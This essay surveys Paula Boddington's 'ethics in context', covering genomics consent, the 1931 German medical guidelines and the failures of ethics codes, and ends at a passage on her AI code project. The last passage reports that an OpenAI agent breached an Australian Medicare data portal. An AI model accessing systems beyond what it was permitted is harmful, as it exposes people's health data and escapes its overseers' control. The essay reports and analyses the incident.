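# Paula Boddington's "ethics in context": from genomics research to AI ethics

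## The Procardis consortium: an ethicist inside a genomics project

Paula Boddington is a British philosopher who works on the ethics of medicine and technology. Her work as the ethicist of a European heart-disease project led to her book *Ethical Challenges in Genomics Research: A Guide to Understanding Ethics in Context* (2012). Genomics is the study of variation across whole genomes, usually with DNA and health data from thousands of people. Boddington then turned to artificial intelligence, with *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and *AI Ethics: A Textbook* (2023). "Ethics in context" fairly describes her approach throughout. She judges an ethical question together with the institutions, professional roles, history and technology in which it arises, more as a habit of attention than as a procedure.

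Boddington was already used to geneticists when she joined Procardis, a heart genomics consortium. By 2006 she was a senior research fellow at Cardiff University's Institute of Medical Genetics. By 2010 she was at the Ethox Centre, a medical-ethics group in Oxford's public health department, as senior researcher in Procardis's ethics programme.

### A million points on the genome

Procardis brought together scientists from several European countries to look for the genetic causes of coronary artery disease. In a recorded talk, *Ethics and genomics research*, Boddington (2010) said that the scientists recruited several thousand people who had survived a heart attack, along with healthy people for comparison, and looked for points where the two groups' DNA differed.

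In a companion talk, *Procardis* (2010), she described what taking part involved. The volunteers came from Italy, Sweden, Germany and the UK, some in trios from one family. They gave health information and a blood sample, from which the laboratories extracted DNA and measured traits such as blood fats. They consented to research on the genetics of cardiovascular disease. The researchers told them that the work might lead to commercial products, and that they would not share in the proceeds or receive individual results. Some did get immediate readings, such as their blood fats.

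The main tool was the genome-wide association scan. Human DNA has roughly three billion positions, and the scan samples about a million of those at which people differ. A variant that is more common in patients than in healthy volunteers may point to the biology of the disease, or the difference may be due to chance. Testing a million points at the conventional one-in-twenty threshold would produce about 50,000 apparent associations by chance alone. Geneticists therefore need very large samples, and they repeat each study on new ones because the first estimate of an association's strength tends to be too high (the "winner's curse"). Few groups can recruit enough people alone, so they pool their data, and this pooling causes much of the ethical trouble.

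### The ethics job

Many scientists encounter ethics as an application to complete before they can start work. Procardis had an in-house ethicist who worked alongside the scientists during the research. This had a loose precedent in the US, where funders reserved part of the genetics budget for "ethical, legal and social implications" (ELSI) after James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, urged close attention to ethics. Boddington described ELSI as work that lawyers, philosophers and social scientists do with researchers and clinicians.

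In the post, she gave public talks, wrote papers with Oxford colleagues, and in 2010 took the problem of "respect for persons" to a workshop at St Hugh's College, Oxford. Some fifty people attended, including staff of the Sanger Institute (a British genome centre), the drug company AstraZeneca and a Wellcome research unit in Kenya. Both Procardis talks end with thanks to her scientific colleagues for discussing the points in them. Such discussions can inform ethical work. The winner's curse, for instance, bears directly on whether a research finding is fit to give to a patient, and a philosopher is much more likely to learn about it from a geneticist she works with than from reading consent forms.

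A weakness of this arrangement is that an ethicist whose post depends on a project has some reason to judge it gently. Boddington's desk was in a public health department with other ethicists and lawyers, which presumably reduced the problem but could not remove it.

The first chapter of the 2012 book, "The 'Ethics Job'", covers the role of the in-house ethicist and how the book came about. Boddington wrote the book to equip researchers, research participants and policy makers to join the debate themselves. Its ten chapters draw on social psychology as well as moral philosophy, and often discuss the institutions where research happens.

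### Rules made for drug trials

Modern research ethics grew out of the discovery that Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners, many of whom died. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set out protections for people in clinical research, and the World Medical Association built on it in the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964. In Boddington's summary of the resulting model, each participant must give informed consent, researchers keep medical information private, refusing to take part has no effect on a patient's care, and anyone may withdraw at any time. Research ethics committees oversee this system and review proposed research on people before it may begin.

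These safeguards suit the trial of a new drug well. The harm is physical and falls on the person who takes the pill. The researcher can describe the pill beforehand, and the volunteer can end the exposure by no longer taking it.

Some formal research ethics procedures are newer than they seem. *Analysis of the Role of Interleukin 6 Receptor Haplotypes*, a genetics paper that draws on Procardis and an older Stockholm heart study called SHEEP, describes how each study obtained consent. Procardis had written consent from every participant and approval from a board at each of its four recruiting centres. SHEEP, which began in 1992, had only spoken consent, because written forms were not yet in use there. A Stockholm ethics board had approved this procedure.

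Boddington gave the history of forced sterilisation as one reason why genetics attracts so much ethical scrutiny. In the first half of the twentieth century, the United States, Sweden and Germany all had policies of sterilising people whom officials judged unfit to reproduce. She also noted that others doubt whether genetic information is special at all, a dispute known as "genetic exceptionalism".

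### Where genomics strains the rules

The typical risk in Procardis, which gave nobody a new drug, was informational harm, meaning harm from what data reveal about a person, family or group. *Ethical implications of the use of whole genome methods in medical research* (2010), by Kaye, Boddington and colleagues, describes this problem for association scans in general. A diagnosis might reach an insurer or employer, or a family might learn that a father is not the biological father. Researchers usually protect participants by removing names from the data and keeping the key elsewhere, but DNA is itself an identifier. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed how to detect one person's DNA within a pooled sample. That person's DNA shifts the pool's average at each marker slightly towards their own type, and the shifts add up over many thousands of markers. Whether data count as anonymous therefore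 depends partly on future statistical methods.

Volunteers who consent to genomic research also disclose something about relatives who have not consented, since parents, children and full siblings share about half their DNA. Many writers have suggested that volunteers talk it over with their families first. Kaye and colleagues were wary of this advice, which they thought might be an empty gesture at a hard problem and, worse, might do damage by ignoring how "delicate and often charged" family life can be. They pointed to genetic counselling as a field with experience of such conversations. Findings may also stigmatise a small or isolated population in which most people never took part. Leaving such populations out does not solve the problem. Boddington pointed out that results from one population may not hold in another, so the people left out may also miss the benefits.

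Volunteers were also consenting to research that nobody could yet describe. Procardis volunteers agreed to research on cardiovascular disease, but the limits of that field are unclear because, as Boddington noted, the disease is linked with type II diabetes, body mass index and inflammation. The Stockholm volunteers of 1992 knew even less about what they were agreeing to, because no recruiter then could have told them about a scan of a million points.

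Researchers usually get round this with broad consent, in which the volunteer agrees to a wide range of future uses and a committee approves each one. Critics object that agreeing to something unspecified is hardly informed consent. Kaye and colleagues reported disagreement over practical details and over whether informed consent should remain the central norm. Some writers would give more weight to veracity, which means telling volunteers frankly how limited confidentiality and withdrawal are. Others would keep autonomy as the underlying value but support it in other ways, such as giving participants seats on governing bodies or software to control how researchers use their data. Caulfield, McGuire and colleagues (2008), in *Research Ethics Recommendations for Whole-Genome Research*, had called a workshop to draft guidelines because the ethics of such research had received so little attention.

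Once researchers have shared a data set and published from it, removing one person's data may be expensive or impossible. How much this matters depends on what the right to withdraw is for, and Kaye and colleagues identified two possible purposes. If the right exists to protect people from harm, a project might reasonably refuse to recall well-guarded data that put nobody at risk. But if people are entitled to control information about themselves, the project needs a way to trace every copy, even when the data are harmless. In a drug trial, nobody had to choose between these purposes because leaving the trial served both.

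International networks make all of this worse. A committee in Stockholm or Oxford approves what happens at its own centre, under its own country's law, but the data are then shared with other centres. Consent agreements differ on whether commercial partners are allowed. Some forbid researchers to return results to participants, while others, Boddington noted, may require it. A study that pools the data is bound by all these agreements, and it is often unclear who in the network is responsible for keeping them.

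### Should researchers tell people what they find?

Procardis told its volunteers that they would get no individual results. Whether a project may do that was still disputed while Boddington held her post. Patients Know Best's *Feeding back to individuals the findings of research on their genes* (2010) describes a public debate on the question. The first questioner asked the geneticist Matt Hurles whether a participant in his study could have the raw data of their own genome. Hurles said no, because the data were "not of a clinical diagnostic standard", and added that anyone who wanted their genome sequenced could go to a commercial company. Many hands went up, and a Norwegian in the audience jumped up to cite Norwegian law.

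Nobody objects to telling participants what a study found overall. Kaye and colleagues also reported some consensus that researchers who come across a serious, treatable condition have a moral obligation to tell the person concerned. People disagreed about whether to report other findings, and there was a strong scientific case for not reporting them. Association scans are research tools, and most of the variants they find raise risk very slightly. Many of the associations also fail to appear again in later studies. Boddington mentioned recent work in which adding every known genetic risk factor for heart disease did not improve risk scores beyond what conventional measures already achieved, and she wondered whether the companies selling such scores were offering "money for old rope".

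Many writers opposed this by appealing to respect for persons. They argued, roughly, that participants are people and not sources of tissue, that respecting people means treating them as entitled to information about themselves, and that researchers must therefore offer them their results. Boddington devoted a chapter of the 2012 book to the phrase, covering both Kant's account of respect and everyday ones. She concluded that people use the phrase loosely and sometimes inconsistently, and that writers on returning results shift between its meanings and so reach conclusions their arguments do not support.

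The Procardis promise shows how such a slide can happen. *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* says that medical ethics has developed an idea of respect centred on ensuring that "nothing is done to persons without their consent". In that sense Procardis respected its volunteers fully, since it told them they would receive no results and they agreed. If respect instead means helping people to run their own lives, the promise looks like a failing, because it withholds something they might use. If it means, as for Kant, never treating a person merely as a means, it would be hard to defend taking a man's blood and keeping quiet about a danger to his life, but it doesn't follow that researchers must send him a million uninterpreted data points. A writer who begins with the Kantian sense, which almost everyone accepts, and ends with a duty to hand over everything has switched to a different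 sense of respect.

Respect can also be a reason to withhold results, because some people would rather not know. When scientists sequenced Watson's own genome, he asked them to withhold one gene, APOE, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Boddington's book includes a section on what Watson did not want to know. Progress Educational Trust's *Seek and ye shall find*, an article from a British genetics charity on the 100,000 Genomes Project, uses an analogy to argue against refusing such information. Nobody would take the family car for a service and forbid the mechanic to mention worn brakes, so why do it with a serious health condition that relatives may share? The analogy works only when the fault can be fixed, so it does not apply to a person with a high risk of a disease that has no treatment.

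Those who favour disclosure can instead argue from beneficence that researchers should pass on information that would save someone from harm. This duty is narrower than one based on autonomy, since it covers only results that someone can act on. It is also easier to defend, and it probably explains most of the agreement about serious, treatable conditions.

Boddington's chapter ends by calling for detailed consideration of different cases, and three examples show why a general principle is not enough. A Procardis scientist might notice a variant that causes familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition of very high cholesterol. Statins treat it, and the volunteer's brothers and sisters may well have it, so there is a strong case for confirming the finding in a clinical laboratory and telling the volunteer. A variant that raises the risk of heart attack by a few per cent gives the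 volunteer nothing to act on, and later studies may not replicate the finding. If the DNA of a family trio shows that the father is not the biological father, the result is certain but medically irrelevant, and it concerns three people who may want different things. All three are "individual results", but the duty to the person varies with the reliability of the test, the availability of treatment and who else in the family is affected.

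A project that decides to tell volunteers about findings still has to work out how. Kaye and colleagues asked whether the duty to tell extends to relatives, and whether it applies to scientists who receive the data second-hand and have never met the volunteer. They wanted projects to have a procedure in place before the first awkward finding, and observed that not all studies had one. They also saw commercial testing changing what volunteers expect, so that people who had given their data as "health information altruists" might come to see themselves as customers.

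Opinion has since moved towards returning more results to participants. The US National Academies' 2018 report *Returning Individual Research Results to Participants* is subtitled "Guidance for a New Research Paradigm", which would have been surprising in 2010. Many guidance documents have also dropped the distinction between "incidental" findings and the ones a study was looking for, because an open-ended search of the genome has no clear boundary between them. There are also more formal roles for ethicists and participants. Genomics England, which ran the 100,000 Genomes Project, has a podcast called *Why do we need to consider ethics in genomics healthcare and research*, whose speakers include the organisation's director of ethics, the chair of its ethics advisory committee and a member of its participant panel.

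### Ethics beyond the committee

The first chapter of the 2012 book gives philosophy three jobs in a field like this: examining the steps in arguments carefully, matching theory with experience, and developing moral thought. The treatment of "respect for persons" is the clearest example of the first. For the second, Boddington's chapter on autonomy sets philosophers' accounts of free choice beside Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were severe electric shocks because a man in authority told them to. A theory of consent that assumes a calm and independent chooser has to account for that, particularly when a doctor or scientist is asking for consent. Developing moral thought is the least definite of the jobs and perhaps the one she cared about most. The chapters end in study questions. One chapter is a practical guide to reading ethics papers critically,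 and it covers how the choice of words for a thing can imply a judgement of it without argument.

She also separates ethics from the work of research ethics committees, which decide whether a proposed study may go ahead. Boddington warned against leaving ethical thought to the committee or to any one part of a project, including the ELSI part, which was in effect her own. Procardis, for example, had approval from four boards and written consent from everyone who took part, but all the difficulties about relatives, future uses and results remained. A scientist who thinks the committee has already dealt with ethics will find it hard to notice any of them.

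Reviewers liked the book, with reservations. David Resnik, writing in the *Monash Bioethics Review* in 2014, called *Ethical Challenges in Genomics Research* "a useful and informative introduction" and thought that experts and policy makers would get something from it too. The reviewer for Progress Educational Trust found it clear and readable but probably too detailed for policy makers and research participants, and expected most of its readers to be researchers. The same reviewer praised Boddington for including examples of scientists behaving well, where books of this kind often dwell on scandals, and for her advice on critical reading, which would help anyone who reads scientific papers. The reviewer's one real complaint, described as mild, was that the book takes a long time to reach genomics because much of its first half introduces medical ethics in general, which might frustrate readers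 who already know the field. A fair amount of the book, including its discussion of hierarchy and of the pressures of time and money on people who mean well, therefore does not depend on genomics.

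## The German medical guidelines of 1931: why a code of ethics can fail

In February 1931 Germany's interior minister issued guidelines on medical experiments. Doctors needed a person's informed consent, and they could not experiment on the dying. Little more than a decade later, German doctors were killing concentration-camp prisoners in experiments. Boddington (2017), in *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, used the case to argue that "a code of ethics is only as good as the institution behind it". She also had in mind more ordinary failures, such as companies that collapsed in corruption scandals while a fine code hung framed on the chief executive's wall. In her view a code makes a real difference only when an organisation builds it into many of its practices. This takes institutional backing, meaning authority, resources, habits and sanctions.

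### What the guidelines required

The guidelines followed a disaster in Lübeck. Between December 1929 and April 1930, 251 newborn babies there received a tuberculosis vaccine by mouth, and 72 died of the disease, according to figures quoted in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. Live tuberculosis bacteria had contaminated the vaccine in the laboratory. Nobody had to warn the parents, because Albert Calmette, one of the vaccine's developers, had persuaded a court that it was routine treatment and no longer an experiment. Julius Moses, a doctor who had complained of "experimental mania" in his profession, drafted the guidelines, which became official after a debate in parliament and the press.

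The English text, *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* (1931), has fourteen sections. It distinguishes "innovative therapy", which a doctor tries in order to help a patient, from "scientific experimentation", which serves research alone. In both cases the person or a legal representative had to agree unambiguously, after receiving relevant information. The only exception was urgent treatment when the doctor could not get consent in time. Doctors also had to weigh harms against benefits, try the procedure on animals first where possible, and record in writing that they had obtained consent. The guidelines forbade exploiting a patient's social hardship and any experiment that endangered a child in any way.

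Moll and Krischel (2023), in *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931*, consider the guidelines' rules on social hardship more advanced than anything in the Nuremberg Code. But they also found a weakness in the wording on information. The German term means roughly "instruction suited to the purpose", which left the doctor to decide how much to tell, and perhaps whose purpose the information should serve.

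Historians describe the legal force of the guidelines differently. *The use and abuse of medical research ethics* (2017) describes them as a standard of reference that was not legally binding. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) calls their main provisions binding because these rested on existing laws about doctors' conduct. The two descriptions are compatible if the guidelines created no new law but restated duties that doctors already had. Either way, there was no formal mechanism to enforce them.

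Nobody repealed the guidelines either, and most accounts have them formally in force until 1945, though Ghooi (2011), in *The Nuremberg Code*, gives 1948. Ghooi also repeats the claim that the defendants at the Nuremberg doctors' trial asked the court to judge them by the 1931 rules, which the prosecutors seem not to have known about. Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist who assisted the court, testified that no written principles of research had existed anywhere before December 1946.

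### A bad institution, or a weak one?

Boddington wrote that doctors "fully aware" of such a code took part in the atrocities. Some of them certainly had the chance to know about the guidelines. The principle of informed consent appeared in two editions of a textbook on medical research, and Hans Reiter, who ran the Reich Health Office, cited the guidelines when he assessed two trials on German participants. According to Czech and colleagues, it is still unclear how much the guidelines affected practice more widely.

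Reiter's assessments suggest that the guidelines kept some force for people the regime counted as German, but they had none for anyone else. Researchers ignored them in the camps, ghettos and asylums, and some sought out such places. Carl Clauberg, a gynaecologist and fertility specialist, asked Heinrich Himmler for access to the women in Auschwitz so that he could study methods of mass sterilisation. A better-worded consent clause would not have helped these women, because the regime had already decided that doctors owed them nothing.

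The institutions of German medicine were strong throughout. The regime appointed the deans of medical schools and the heads of professional associations, and between 50 and 65 per cent of doctors had joined the Nazi Party by 1945. *Lectures on Inhumanity* describes how lectures on medical ethics became compulsory for German medical students in 1939. Their central principle was that the good of the German people came before that of any patient. Boddington's sentence is literally true of this case, since the code turned out no better than the institutions behind it. But her point that codes need strong backing explains only part of what happened, because German medicine had plenty of authority and discipline and used them to support a different ethics.

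An earlier and less extreme episode supports her argument better. In 1900, Prussia issued a directive requiring consent for experiments that were not meant to treat the patient. It followed a scandal over the venereologist Albert Neisser, who had injected eight healthy people with syphilis serum, four of whom later developed the disease. He paid a fine of 300 marks and became a full professor a few years later. Moll and Krischel report that after the directive, Paul Ehrlich had a new syphilis drug tried on several hundred patients without their consent, and in 1912 Friedrich Franz Friedmann had 53 orphans vaccinated without asking their guardians. Prussia had a code on paper and a profession that mostly stood by its own members, but it was not a dictatorship of the Nazi kind. Boddington herself warned that policy drawn from the most graphic cases tends to be skewed, which is a reason to give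 the Prussian example more weight than the one she chose.

Institutions do not explain everything, though, as Boddington acknowledged. Few health professionals openly refused to take part in Nazi crimes, but the regime rarely punished those who refused, and no psychiatrist had to join the programmes for killing patients. The Nuremberg judges rejected the excuse of following orders, and Boddington added that following a code is no substitute for morality either.

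### Obedience and routine

Boddington first worked on these themes in genomics. In her 2012 book, the chapter that discusses Milgram then describes how institutions turn consent into a routine. The next chapter, on the social setting of science, covers money, teamwork and authority, then obstacles to acting well: shortage of time, dehumanisation, conformity, moral disengagement (finding reasons why one's usual standards do not apply) and diffusion of responsibility (feeling less responsible because others in the group could act).

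In Milgram's first published experiment (1963), forty men each played "teacher" to a "learner" in another room. An experimenter told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage from 15 to 450 in steps of 15. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, and 26 of the forty men went on to 450 volts. In later versions, only about a fifth of the men obeyed to the end when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and only a tenth did when two other "teachers" (also actors) refused to go on.

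These variations matter more to Boddington's argument than the famous first figure, because similar people behaved very differently when their situation changed. The first figure has also become harder to interpret, since Gina Perry and colleagues (2020), working from Milgram's archive, found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Obedience is a poor explanation for someone like Clauberg, who asked for permission to do what he did.

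Boddington also drew on Philip Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, which randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and in which many guards turned cruel. Zimbardo planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days, when Christina Maslach, who was not part of the study, saw it and protested. Boddington took this to show the value of having someone from outside the group. Later work has seriously undermined the claim that giving ordinary people a guard's role is enough to make them cruel. Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) used recordings and archives to show that the organisers had coached the guards, and that the student playing the warden had pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. In a prison study that Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran with the BBC, the guards never settled into their role and the prisoners overthrew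 them.

The Stanford prison experiment is no longer evidence for the power of roles. Boddington's argument about institutions is weakened less, because guards who turn harsh after their superiors tell them to are an example of an institution influencing behaviour.

"Administrative evil" is Guy Adams and Danny Balfour's term for serious harm done by people who follow an organisation's ordinary procedures. Boddington took up the idea in both books. In 2017 she distinguished between harm caused by failing to apply a policy and harm caused by applying it. She thought the second danger grew as a system became more efficient, more automated and more distant from human feeling. The Nazi killing of psychiatric patients is an extreme example. Hospital directors filled in questionnaires about their patients, and could do so correctly without having to see what happened next. Roughly forty medical consultants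 used the answers to help decide whom to kill. The programme killed at least 70,273 people between January 1940 and August 1941.

### How a code can make matters worse

Boddington thought a code that nobody backs could do harm. Her first worry was that people would treat ethics as somebody else's job. She cited the workshop paper by Caulfield and colleagues on whole-genome research, which discusses how responsibility gets lost in large research groups spread over many places. She expected the same in AI, where many people work on separate parts of a system. In the classic experiment on this, John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) let students overhear what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it too.

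Making one person responsible for ethics, such as a "Chief Values Officer", ensures that problems don't belong to nobody, but Boddington saw that it may also lead everyone else to stop thinking about them. The same was true of her own post in Procardis. Whether such an appointment helps probably depends on whether the officer advises colleagues on their decisions or makes the decisions for them.

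Her second worry was box-ticking, where people follow the letter of the code or look for a lenient review board, and completing the paperwork becomes the goal. Hospital staff talk of "consenting the patient", as if consent were something one does to a person. In *Public trust and 'ethics review' as a commodity*, Samuel and Farsides (2017) quote an interviewee who said that the consent form for Genomics England's 100,000 Genomes Project looked "very slick", but that a nurse or doctor needed more than an hour to go through it with someone who might just have learned they had cancer.

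Even so, people who have to make the decisions often want more rules. In *Practising genomics ethically*, Sahan and Lyle report that NHS laboratory scientists at a special meeting of the UK Genethics Forum felt their responsibilities to patients were growing. The scientists struggled with how to interpret and report results, especially when a case had not come through the genetics service, and most concluded that they needed clearer instructions and a standard approach. Sahan and Lyle argued instead that two similar cases may justifiably end in different decisions, so written guidance should inform judgement but cannot replace it. They favour "ethical preparedness", in which staff have the skills, confidence and time to work through problems as they arise.

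This is close to Boddington's view, but the scientists had a point. Someone alone with an ambiguous result and a queue of other samples may have no time to deliberate. Clear guidance also gives junior staff something to cite when a senior colleague disagrees. Preparedness depends on employers paying for hours of discussion, and without that discussion, telling staff to use their judgement leaves them to cope alone.

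Boddington's third worry was that moral display can replace action. Milgram thought that voicing doubts let his participants keep seeing themselves as good people, which made it easier to keep pressing the switches. Boddington considered this important enough to state twice. However, this was Milgram's interpretation, and he did not test it by comparing people who could object with people who could not. Many of those who finally refused had also begun by protesting. Boddington also mentioned research by Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard on the "paradox of meritocracy", in which organisations that advertised their commitment to merit could show more bias in favour of men than other organisations.

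A code may also calm the public without changing anything they were worried about. Samuel and Farsides looked for this at Genomics England by interviewing 20 people who worked for the company or were associated with it. Nearly all of them said that the ethics arrangements helped to win public trust, and one found it easier to talk to patients when there was an ethics board to mention. But the board was more than a display, since its members were still troubled by how consent worked in practice, and the project had redrafted its forms after hearing from patients. The interviewees were insiders and unlikely to call their own work a sham, though some did worry that appearances were replacing substance. They saw no need to discuss whether bringing genomics into the NHS was worthwhile, so if the ethics board reassured people on that question, it did so without having examined it.

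### Do codes change decisions?

Most of this evidence concerns people under pressure, or organisations in general. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a code directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios about decisions at work, and told some participants to consider the code of the ACM, the main international society for computing. This instruction made no observable difference to their answers.

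Boddington doubted that easily signed declarations change anything. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues had reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed a statement of honesty at the top rather than the bottom. The same team failed to reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

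The software study supports the claim that a code on its own does little. It does not support the stronger claim that codes make things worse, because the developers who saw the code answered no worse than the others. Nor did it test institutional backing, because the participants were answering a survey and their choices had no consequences for them. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño came closer to testing this in 1993, when they surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges. Students at colleges with an honour code reported less cheating, but students' beliefs about their peers' behaviour mattered more than the code. The survey cannot establish causes, but its results are what one would expect if Boddington is right.

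### Lines in the sand

Boddington's last worry was that limits erode gradually. Her example was choosing an embryo's sex for social reasons, which British opinion had ruled out completely about thirty years earlier but policy makers had since considered. Milgram's switches worked similarly, since few people would have begun at 450 volts. She did not assume that every such change is bad. People may relax a rule because the harm they feared never came, or because they have reconsidered what counts as harm. But it is hard to distinguish this from a series of small steps towards something they would have refused at the start.

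The argument can also be applied to a recent case involving Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, though this application is not Boddington's. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Critics saw the company as abandoning its promise as the race got closer. In November 2026 The Next Web reported on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

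Boddington had anticipated something like the company's defence. She wrote that a strict code can constrain conscientious professionals while outsiders do as they please, and may leave the professionals less able to counter the dangers the outsiders create. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause was always going to be hard to keep when rivals were close behind, which is when it would have mattered. Still, the company changed its policy openly and in one step, so critics could object at once, which is harder when a limit is loosened gradually.

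Anthropic can still choose to pause. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was the company's own decision, and it is free to end it at any time.

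## The Oxford project on a code for AI researchers

Boddington's 2017 book is about a professional code, which applies to individual researchers whoever employs them. Anthropic's promise to pause, by contrast, bound only Anthropic, which could change it. Doctors and engineers have long had professional codes, and the book came out of a small Oxford project whose members hoped to learn from them.

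The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to prevent large-scale harm from powerful technologies, chose the project for one of its 2015 grants. *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (Kumar, 2016) gives the recommended sum as $125,000. Boddington worked with Michael Wooldridge, the head of Oxford's computer science department, and Peter Millican of its philosophy faculty. They planned to apply lessons from medical codes to AI in medicine, self-driving cars and automated trading, and to ask whether a code could reduce the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The main result was the book, which mostly discusses the conditions a code would need in order to work and does not include a finished code.

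Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded the grant. Musk helped found OpenAI later in 2015, so one donor had a stake in the project's subject. His connection was less direct than Boddington's in Procardis, where she studied the consortium that employed her.

### What came from genomics

Boddington wrote in the preface that parallels with genetics and genomics had influenced the book. In all these fields, technology was changing fast and raising questions about how people think of themselves as human beings. In Chapter 3 she notes that people who build different parts of an AI system may not know each other, and that the results may affect millions of people far away. She cites "Boddington 2011" for work on responsibility in such networks, which the reference list shows to be the genomics book under an earlier date.

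The same chapter draws on a case in which some scientific institutions would share data only with "good data sharers", who gave data in return. Poorly funded laboratories with little to give lost out. Boddington compared this with an Icelandic AI institute that refused to work with organizations that got a significant share of their funding from the military. She pointed out that such a rule excludes researchers who cannot find other money, but did not say that the institute was wrong.

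The genomics book has a chapter on responsibility, which moves from the duties of doctors to those of medical researchers, and then to "chains of responsibility" in research networks and the legal duty of care. Doctors and researchers have different duties. According to *Genomic testing as a hybrid space* (2019), patients usually expect to benefit personally from clinical care and can presume that a doctor offers only beneficial options. A researcher aims to produce knowledge, mostly for future patients, and may never meet the people whose data are in the study.

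A researcher's legal duties to others may be very limited. The British Geological Survey had tested wells in Bangladesh, but not for arsenic, and a man who fell ill from the water sued. UK Human Rights Blog's *Duty of care in genomic medicine* (2017) quotes Lord Hoffmann, who found that the survey owed no duty of care because it had "no control whatever" over the supply of drinking water. The post considers whether genomics is different, since patients with undiagnosed conditions turn to sequencing for answers and may assume that the researcher is acting for them.

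If duty depends on control, each member of a large network has a truthful excuse, which is that they controlled only a small part of the work. Diffusion of responsibility then comes from how the work is divided as well as from psychological weakness.

Boddington did not think AI research could simply adopt medicine's rules. In *Rocky ethical territory to traverse to reach AI code*, she pointed out that regulators had forced social science into a model made for medical research, which had probably hampered a good deal of valid work.

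### How a professional code works

Boddington's account of professional codes begins with the fact that professionals know things their clients do not. Clients therefore cannot easily tell good work from bad and have to rely on trust. This gap is the gradient of vulnerability, and the usual duties in a code address it. Because clients cannot check a professional's competence, professionals undertake to keep their skills up to date and to stay within what they know. They also undertake to disclose the risks, which clients cannot see, and they must be able to explain what they did and why.

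A professional body enforces these duties by disciplining members, and in some professions an expelled member can no longer practise. Boddington thought that respect for the body and the risk of losing income and standing also mattered. Outsiders can add to the pressure. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish clinical trials that had not been registered before they began, because drug companies had been suppressing negative results. Boddington also noted that a code may protect the financial interests of the profession's members and is unlikely to address whether their work is worth doing at all.

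All of this assumes that professionals control what they make. Boddington told Davey in the interview *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington* (2017) that a structural engineer has no leeway to say "Oh I didn't know that was going to fall down". The model also assumes that a field changes slowly enough for its members to keep up.

### Where AI does not fit

Nobody has to join a profession to build AI. The IEEE, the largest professional body for engineers, had more than 400,000 members when Boddington was writing, but a developer could ignore it and keep working. She imagined someone working alone in their mother's basement who might be malicious or, perhaps more dangerously, well-meaning but careless and convinced of a mission to save the world. Such a person could not afford to train a leading model today, but could adapt one that someone else had released.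 The lack of a profession matters just as much inside large companies, where an engineer expelled from the IEEE would lose some prestige but probably not their job.

Money and computing power are also concentrated in a few AI companies, which makes the imbalance of power between them and everyone else much greater than that between a doctor and a patient. Some of these companies influence what people read online, and so affect the public debate that a good code would need. A professional code is badly suited to this kind of power because it applies to engineers rather than to the owners who decide what they build.

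Boddington's third and most original reason is that developers may not understand their own systems, which leaves the experts themselves vulnerable to what they have made. She accepted that doctors often don't know exactly how a treatment works, but thought that medicine had strong safety checks to make up for this and that medical knowledge was steadily growing. With some AI, explaining a decision might be impossible even in principle. She slightly overstates the contrast, since trials can show that a drug is safe enough without explaining how it works, and developers can test AI systems too. But unlike an approved drug, a general-purpose AI system is given new kinds of task every day.

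Her interview with Davey illustrates the problem with an example, software from Northpointe that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe could have explained how the software worked, but it treated its method as a trade secret, so the courts could not inspect it. The software is therefore a poor example of a system that its own makers cannot understand. An ordinary professional duty to explain would have helped there, but it would help much less with a large neural network, where the developer has no better explanation to give. Boddington answered that developers should at least say how much they do and don't know, and what the risks are.

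Boddington's last reason was that existing codes deal with how professionals behave and with the effects of their products, but she thought a code for AI also had to cover the behaviour of the machines themselves. *Towards a code of ethics in AI* (2017), from Oxford's Department of Computer Science, lists as a theme of the project that existing approaches to ethics often include too little about agency, the capacity to decide and act, and how it relates to morality.

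A code for AI researchers has to set out in advance what people should do about a machine's behaviour. British research funders had treated that behaviour roughly as just another effect of a product in their Principles of Robotics, which class robots as products and leave responsibility with people. This view is right about blame, but software that chooses its own steps, unlike a bridge, also needs rules about what it may do, and someone has to decide how closely to watch it. Boddington made a related point with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. The apprentice was both incompetent and unsupervised, and she stressed that the people who supervise AI need supervision too.

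### The Medicare breach

A 2026 incident can be used to test the model, though Boddington did not apply it this way herself. In June, one of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

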